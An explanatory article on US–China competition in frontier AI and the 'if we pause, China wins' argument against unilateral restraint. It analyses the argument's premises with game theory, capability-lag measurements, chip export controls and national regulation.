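# Competition between states in AI research and the argument against unilateral restraint

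## The competing states and the argument against holding back alone

Several states are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to be the first to use them in their economies and armed forces. The United States and China are well ahead of the rest. Whenever someone proposes slowing AI research, politicians, company heads and think tanks respond with much the same argument: if the United States and the United Kingdom hold back for safety or ethical reasons, countries with fewer scruples will overtake them. This argument rests on at least five separate claims, and someone can accept some of them and reject others.

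### The competitors

American companies run most of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Another American company, Nvidia, designs most of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. The United States has far more of this processing power, known as *compute*, than any other country. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, the analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. At that time, the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion during 2026, and they have since raised their plans. The US government also restricts the sale of the most advanced chips to China.

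China is the closest rival. In January 2025 its start-up DeepSeek released a model called R1, which sent technology shares falling and caused widespread worry in Washington (Miller 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee). Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, a yearly average of less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to American export controls and limited capital. It also describes a Chinese approach that differs from the American one, though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of building human-level AI.

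The United Kingdom is in a stranger position because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet. In November 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models, but Britain has little compute of its own. A purely British slowdown would mainly restrict Alphabet's research in Britain, and Alphabet could carry on elsewhere. When British speakers warn of losing the race, they mostly mean losing an American lead.

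Russia has no laboratory near the frontier of AI research. It figures in the debate because of its weapons and because Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have money and energy, and they build large data centres that depend on American chips.

### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the research that produces them. Many of the companies that build it aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most cognitive tasks as well as competent people. Some also aim to create *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. President Donald Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so his remarks about it may refer to ordinary systems. *Loss of control*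 means that AI systems act outside human control and nobody can bring them back under it. Most of the calls for a halt are about this danger.

In an *AI race*, each competitor speeds up because it expects the others to. Heavy investment on both sides does not by itself make a race, since each side might have its own reasons to invest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States, but that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the race is so far somewhat one-sided.

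*Unilateral restraint* means slowing, limiting or stopping some AI work without a matching promise from rivals. *Mutual restraint* means that two or more competitors do so, each on condition that the others do the same. In 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, tried to move from unilateral to mutual restraint by writing to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms, asking them to slow down as leading American firms were proposing to do. None had replied by 20 September, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026). A *safety commitment* is a public promise by a government or laboratory to test, limit or withhold AI systems under stated conditions. It can be unilateral or mutual, and keeping it can take a great deal of time or almost none.

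### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Restraint costs speed.** A state that tests its systems for longer, trains smaller ones or stops training will advance more slowly than it otherwise would.
2. **Rivals would not slow down too.** They face fewer legal, political and ethical constraints, so they would carry on.
3. **Rivals are close enough to overtake.** The *lead*, meaning how far one competitor's AI is ahead of another's, is short enough for a slowdown to use it up.
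4. **The leader gains a large and lasting advantage.** Coming second would be a serious loss, and hard to reverse.
5. **A rival's lead would be worse than the danger of going on.** Advanced AI may be risky, but the risk is smaller than the harm of letting the rival have it first.

Therefore it is wrong for a state to hold back alone.

The first three premises imply that restraint will put the rival ahead. The last two explain why that would be bad enough to outweigh the reasons for restraint. The argument depends on all five. If the rival were ten years behind, a state could pause for a year and keep its lead, however ruthless the rival was. Losing the lead would also be tolerable if the first state to build a powerful system gained little from it.

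Premise 1 looks obvious for a complete halt but less so for milder measures. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on the game theory of a halt, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat safety measures such as checks and staged releases as both reducing the risk and slowing progress in capability.

Premise 4 concerns the *winner's advantage*, which is how much better off the first to reach very powerful AI is than the runner-up. People who think it is large usually give two reasons. One is that AI systems can help with AI research, so a small lead might grow quickly as each generation speeds up the next. The other is military. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that a superintelligence could make an opponent's nuclear deterrent worthless by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that other analysts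 doubt this.

Premise 5 has two versions, and speakers shift between them. In the national version, the harm is to the United States or its allies, who would have to live under a stronger China. In the impartial version, the harm is to everyone, because an authoritarian government would shape the world's future. The difference matters because loss of control would also endanger countries other than the one that caused it. An official who considers only national interests has to weigh that shared danger against the harm of losing to the rival. Someone who considers everybody's interests has to show that the rival's victory would be worse for humanity, which is harder to show.

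Another argument for premise 5 is that if the rival continues anyway, stopping at home leaves the danger in place and under the control of someone who may be less careful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used this reasoning in September 2026 against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. ITIF (2026) wrote that an American ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks".

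### Who has made the argument

The present debate dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter warned that competition was pushing laboratories to cut corners on safety.

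Its signatories addressed all laboratories, so they wanted mutual restraint, but critics responded as if only the West would stop. *Stop the AI Pause*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that "advocates of a unilateral halt" overlook how it could erode the advantages that democracies hold over China. Treating mutual restraint as unilateral depends on premise 2, which the commentary supports by noting that the Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them. If that example carries over to AI, it also counts against mutual restraint, since a rival might sign an agreement and then cheat.

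In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series with a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail". Rendall and colleagues list him among the writers who hold that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, which is premise 4 in about its strongest form. Roussel and colleagues cite him for the different point that each state has a reason to continue even where both would be better off stopping together. Later that year, a position from the technology world became official advice to Congress when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

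The second large call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came on 22 October 2025. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. According to the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

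James Pethokoukis replied for the American Enterprise Institute within days. He wrote that a halt would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues, who quote the reply, put Wu's announcement shortly after the statement. This seems to be a mistake, because CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists an NBC News report of 4 October on Alibaba's ambitions. Since Alibaba's plan seems to predate the statement, it is decent evidence that a large Chinese company wanted superintelligence anyway, but it doesn't show how Chinese companies or their government would react if American companies stopped.

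By 2026 leaders in American business and government were making the argument. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump rejected demands for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). His summary was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which states only premise 4.

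Trump gave a fuller version of the argument on 6 November 2026, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. He was speaking to Ross Douthat at the White House, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Asked whether America should accept the risks of AI in order to beat China, Trump replied that the risks were manageable. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said, and that would leave the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage". He added that the United States was in first place and that "China has no guardrails", as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported. Trump states or implies all five premises here, though the remark about guardrails cannot be literally true, since China has AI rules of its own. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) records that he also said in the interview that he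 did not mind guardrails, so long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position". So even Trump, at least in November, was not applying the argument to every kind of rule.

Companies reason about each other in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe the argument that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. They attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), Aschenbrenner, and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026).

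### Two games

Much of the disagreement about the argument is about which of two simple games the states are playing. In both, two players each choose to pause or to race without knowing what the other will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend wants to leave alone.

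The better known of the two games is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells the original story, in which the police hold two partners in crime and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. The table below applies the game to AI. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one, from 1 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best.

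| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and the same holds for China, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure in the popular form of the argument: we would like to stop, but we cannot, because they would build it anyway. The essay quotes one advocate as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button".

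In the *trust dilemma*, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only for fear that the other will defect. The only change to the table is that each player's top two outcomes swap places.

| Trust dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by matching the other's choice to pause or race. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

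Suppose the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China pausing. In the trust dilemma, pausing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to pause were a disaster worth −4 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above six sevenths, or about 86%. Two governments that both prefer a joint pause may therefore still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point whatever *p* is.

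Researchers disagree about which table fits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) models the competition as the first game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the second. It starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing share, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It then argues that racing for this advantage makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy at home more likely, so a state that takes survival seriously should prefer a joint pause to winning the race. The disagreement turns on whether a state would rather win alone or stop together, which depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks winning would be.

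Both tables give the lowest payoff to a state that pauses while its rival races, so both support the conclusion that holding back alone is wrong if the rival does race. They differ over premise 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the premise follows from the payoffs, so even a rival that is scrupulous about everything else would race. In the trust dilemma, the premise is a guess about what the rival expects, and letters, inspections or a visible first step might change that expectation. Premise 5 corresponds to the ranking of the two lowest outcomes, with pausing alone below a race between both states. Some people consider loss of control bad enough to reverse that ranking, and neither table applies to them.

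### A halt, ordinary rules, and limits on particular uses

People use the argument against three different kinds of restraint. One is a halt to frontier research, as in the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement and the Sanders–Casar bill. Another is ordinary regulation, such as consumer protection, reporting duties and audits. The third is an ethical limit on a particular use, such as a rule that no machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

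People in American politics often extend the argument against a halt to ordinary regulation. The Washington Post's *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating*, an opinion piece, attacked a clause in a House budget bill that would have barred US states from regulating AI for ten years. Most of the laws affected had little to do with training frontier models. Other opponents of a halt distinguish it from regulation. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) warns that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind, but it also calls for incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. That position is consistent, because the argument's premises can hold for a halt without holding for an audit.

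Premise 1 holds for a six-month stop in training, which delays progress by up to six months, more or less by definition. A US state law that obliges employers to tell applicants when software has screened them creates some paperwork for employers but takes no training time from any laboratory. Opponents of such laws can answer that fifty different state statutes add up to a real burden, and perhaps they do, but opponents then need to estimate the delay and give a reason to think it is long enough for China to catch up.

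Premise 2 is at least open to doubt for nuclear launch decisions, because several nations have given assurances on the subject, as Rendall and colleagues note. By contrast, none of the Chinese firms had answered Khanna's request to slow frontier research. Rendall and colleagues are still not fully reassured, because the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system serves as a precedent for automating the launch decision, and a weaker state that feels it is losing ground might be tempted to do the same. A rule that keeps a human in charge of the launch doesn't slow research. It may delay a state's reaction, perhaps by minutes in a crisis, and an opponent could exploit that delay even if its frontier AI were years behind.

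## How far the United States leads and how long a pause would take to lose it

Whether the United States would lose its lead by halting frontier research depends on how long the lead is and how fast Chinese laboratories would advance during the halt. Researchers have measured the lead in several ways, but they can only infer China's speed during an American pause from the available evidence.

### The gap in models

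Three organizations produce most of the figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests on Chinese models and published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. Its first public comparison of open-weight models with the frontier on such tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, came out in July 2026.

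Some of these figures compare countries, and others compare *open-weight* models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Customers can use closed models only through the developer's service.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
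| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

The four-month figure uses a generous standard. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

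CAISI uses a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

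DeepSeek's own account suggests a smaller gap. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. DeepSeek itself claimed less, conceding a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The smaller gap comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%.

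Private tests are better evidence here because developers can tune their models to public ones. An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. This is less of a concern with CAISI's tests, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores. CAISI is an American government body evaluating a Chinese competitor, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

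AISI measured a narrower gap, but only in hacking. It gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old American model on the separate tasks, but got only as far as a model almost seven months old on the network attack. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

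That trend may already have ended. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to turn a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In October, a measurement listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the open-weight lag in hacking at six to seven months.

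### Open weights and countries

The open-weight lag is a different measure from China's lag, though people often quote one as the other. In the spring of 2026 the two were close, because the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6 points, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower. But American companies also publish open weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and Chinese companies keep some models closed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases. If other Chinese laboratories did the same, the open-weight lag would grow without any change in China's actual position.

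The open-weight lag measures how soon anyone, including Russia or a criminal group, can run a model of a given ability. The argument about restraint depends instead on the national lag, and an estimate of about six to eight months fits the broad tests better than four. Neither measure includes unreleased models. Epoch points out that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, so the American lead may be longer than any of these figures.

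### The gap in chips

The United States leads in capability by some months, but its lead in compute is much larger. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same over time, and that this is why the capability gap has too.

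A pause would affect the American lead in models differently from the lead in compute. A law against training larger models would hold back American models from the day it took effect, but it would leave existing data centres in place. If companies kept building data centres during the pause, they could resume training with a greater advantage in compute than before. Premise 1, that restraint slows progress, is therefore true of models during a pause but less clearly true of the capacity to build them afterwards. That capacity depends largely on whether investors would keep paying for data centres that could not be used to train frontier models, and they might not.

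American export controls aim to protect the country's lead in compute. A laboratory short of chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the stated aim as restraining Chinese military modernisation.

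The controls covered the sale of chips, which left Chinese companies free to rent them. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

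The rule that the department released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, is mainly an attempt to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than the millions of chips that Epoch expects the new American data centres to hold. Linked data centres count together, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading its rental over them.

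Under the rule, a foreign data centre that starts renting that much power to a Chinese company also needs authorisation for chips it bought earlier, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that file reports. Officials will judge applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to know how much Chinese laboratories will lose.

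The policy on direct sales moved the other way earlier in the year. In January 2026 the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition limits shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers receive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best, is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Each sale slightly reduces the lead in compute, so the administration has accepted some loss of the lead for reasons unrelated to safety.

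The case for the export controls is that compute seems to limit Chinese laboratories more than talent does. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because China is behind in making chips. It also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap may be widening. An argument against the controls is that Chinese models are only months behind after four years of controls. This evidence is limited because nobody knows how close the models would be without them. Smuggling and renting have also weakened the controls, so their record is weak evidence of what stricter ones would do.

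Critics also say that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) partly supports this. It quotes Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chips, though he added that they are "probably many years behind". Buyers who turn down a foreign chip they are allowed to buy probably expect Washington to cut them off again, or are under pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips. Either way, relaxing the controls may not undo the effect. Bessent has an interest in saying that China is far behind, and Epoch is less sure about the long run, when it thinks China has better odds of catching up. The controls may lengthen the American lead for a few years and shorten it later.

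### What the follower takes from the leader

Chinese laboratories avoid some research by learning from published papers, and even from the news alone that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing for training. Epoch also mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

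American laboratories also learn from Chinese ones. They read DeepSeek's papers and can study its models. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so published weights help the United States at least as much as they help China.

*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, mostly helps the follower because it passes some of the stronger model's abilities to the weaker one. DW reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models. The amounts of data are modest. Epoch AI estimates that researchers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

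It is unclear how much distillation helps. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with about as many active parameters as R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, but a very small version scored 28.9%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, so using them well is a research problem of its own. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but does not remove it.

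If the follower depends on the leader in these ways, a pause by the leader would also slow the follower, because it would have no newer American models to distil or new breakthroughs to copy.

### How long a pause uses up the lead

In a simple, illustrative model, the leader is *L* months ahead, measured in months of progress at normal speed. If the leader stops and the follower continues at a fraction *f* of its normal speed, the follower gains *f* months of progress every month. It therefore catches up after *L*/*f* months and then moves ahead.

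| Lead | *f* = 1 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. If the United States began that pause with a four-month lead, it would finish two months behind at *f* = 1 and one month ahead at *f* = 0.5. With an eight-month lead, it would finish two months ahead at *f* = 1 and five months ahead at *f* = 0.5.

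Published lags are only a rough guide to *L*. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but the formula needs the time the follower would take to reach the leader's current position. The two differ when the leader has recently sped up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

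The evidence on *f* is mixed. Epoch credits most of the notable advances, including the reasoning models, to OpenAI and Google, which suggests that Chinese progress would slow without them. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently do a good deal of research themselves, and DeepSeek has invented efficient methods of its own. The steady lag is consistent both with a follower that relies on copying and with an independent one whose compute grows at the same rate as the leader's.

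There is also reason to expect *f* to change during the pause. At first the follower can still learn from everything the leader has already published and released. It runs out of things to copy only as it comes close to the leader. So *f* may stay near 1 for most of the catching up and fall just when the follower would have to advance by itself, with far less compute. In that case, China could draw level about as fast as opponents of restraint suppose, but would then find it harder to pull ahead. The leader could lower *f* earlier by restricting access to its best models. *f* could also exceed 1 if the Chinese government responded to an American pause by spending more, or if researchers left American laboratories for Chinese ones.

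Milder measures use up the lead much more slowly. If the leader keeps a fraction *s* of its speed, the follower draws level after *L*/(*f* − *s*) months, provided *f* is larger than *s*. Suppose that audits and longer testing slow American laboratories by a tenth, so that *s* = 0.9, and China doesn't slow. A four-month lead then lasts 40 months. If Chinese progress also slows by a tenth, the lead lasts indefinitely.

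The model leaves out the use of AI to speed up AI research, which would make any pause reduce the lead by more. American companies already use their own AI this way, and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening as a result. If so, a leader that paused would lose the months of the pause and also the amount its lead would have grown in that time.

### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

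Some people oppose a pause now but accept that one may be necessary later. They want the United States to keep a long lead so that it can be more cautious when the systems become more dangerous. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued that a healthy lead would leave the country room to give some of it up for safety. By the formula, a government that is eight months ahead and wants to keep two months in reserve could pause for a year at *f* = 0.5, because China would make six months of progress in that time. Waiting would also let safety researchers spend the pause studying the dangerous systems themselves, which do not exist yet.

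The objection is that leaders seldom choose to give up a lead once they have it. A pause would come late, when AI is most powerful and, if premise 4 is right, being first is worth most. An official who thinks an eight-month lead is too valuable to risk today will probably think the same of a longer lead later. In November, Trump argued against holding back while saying that the United States was already ahead.

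Competition among American companies makes it even harder to use the national lead for a pause, because no single company holds that lead. In Epoch's spring 2026 data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within about four points of each other. OpenAI's was nearly eight points ahead of the best Chinese model but less than three ahead of Google's. A company that paused alone would be overtaken by an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up, so only a government or an agreement among the companies could use the national lead to pause.

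Supporters of waiting can reply that without a lead the choice to pause never arises. This is a fair point, and it gives people who want a pause a reason to support chip controls, which slow the follower without requiring the leader to go faster. But it doesn't show that the leader would ever stop. If a government promised now to pause under stated conditions, and could not easily withdraw the promise, that would be better evidence that it would stop than a general intention to be careful later.

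A leader can also use its lead for safety without pausing. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones as preparation time, when defenders of computer networks can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A shorter lead gives them less time, and they benefit only if the leading companies give them early access.

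## Which states are less constrained, and by what

How fast China would advance during an American pause depends partly on what, if anything, would hold its laboratories back. Premise 2 is that rivals face fewer legal, political and ethical constraints, so they would carry on. "Constrained" can mean four things here:

- laws that bind the companies building AI;
- laws that bind the state itself, for example when its police want to use AI;
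- professional ethics, which researchers enforce on one another;
- pressure for caution from the public or from political leaders.

A country can be strict in one of these and lax in the others. Premise 2 depends only on the constraints that would slow frontier research. A rule about how chatbots talk to children, for example, doesn't limit how large a model a company may train.

### Laws that bind companies

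China regulated consumer AI earlier than most countries. Since March 2022, companies with influential recommendation algorithms have had to file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023 and rules on generative AI in August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

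In China, a company must register a public chatbot and assess its security before launch. Under official technical guidance from 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to breaches of privacy, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A national standard now covers the same topics. In a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

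The register has large gaps. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 entries and found that they record families of models and rarely individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share one entry. The register also leaves out research that companies do not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a far more powerful model and use it internally without filing anything. A halt to frontier research would target this kind of work.

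China's newest binding rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They deal mainly with emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). The rules ban virtual partners for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The December 2025 draft exempted companies' in-house systems and products for users abroad (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*).

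None of these duties increases with a model's capability. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion about China's binding rules in general. Those rules govern applications and their effects on users, and they do not require frontier developers to assess what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it.

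Chinese officials do write about those dangers. TC260, a national standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. The preface describes AI that is starting to improve itself and may move beyond human control. The framework also makes AI innovation the first priority, and it has no legal force. In 华侨网's interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

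The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Federal testing of models is voluntary and no single agency is clearly in charge of it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Britain has no law on training frontier models either, and its AI Security Institute tests them with the companies' consent.

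Chinese companies face tighter rules than American ones on what a chatbot may say and how it treats its users. California's law requires more on dangerous capabilities than any binding Chinese rule does, and China's existing rules would barely slow frontier research.

### Laws that bind the state

The Chinese state restricts itself much less than it restricts companies. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to government bodies, but China has no independent courts to enforce it against the police or the Communist Party. The police use facial recognition and linked databases to track people, most intensively in Xinjiang, where these systems have helped them choose Uyghurs for detention.

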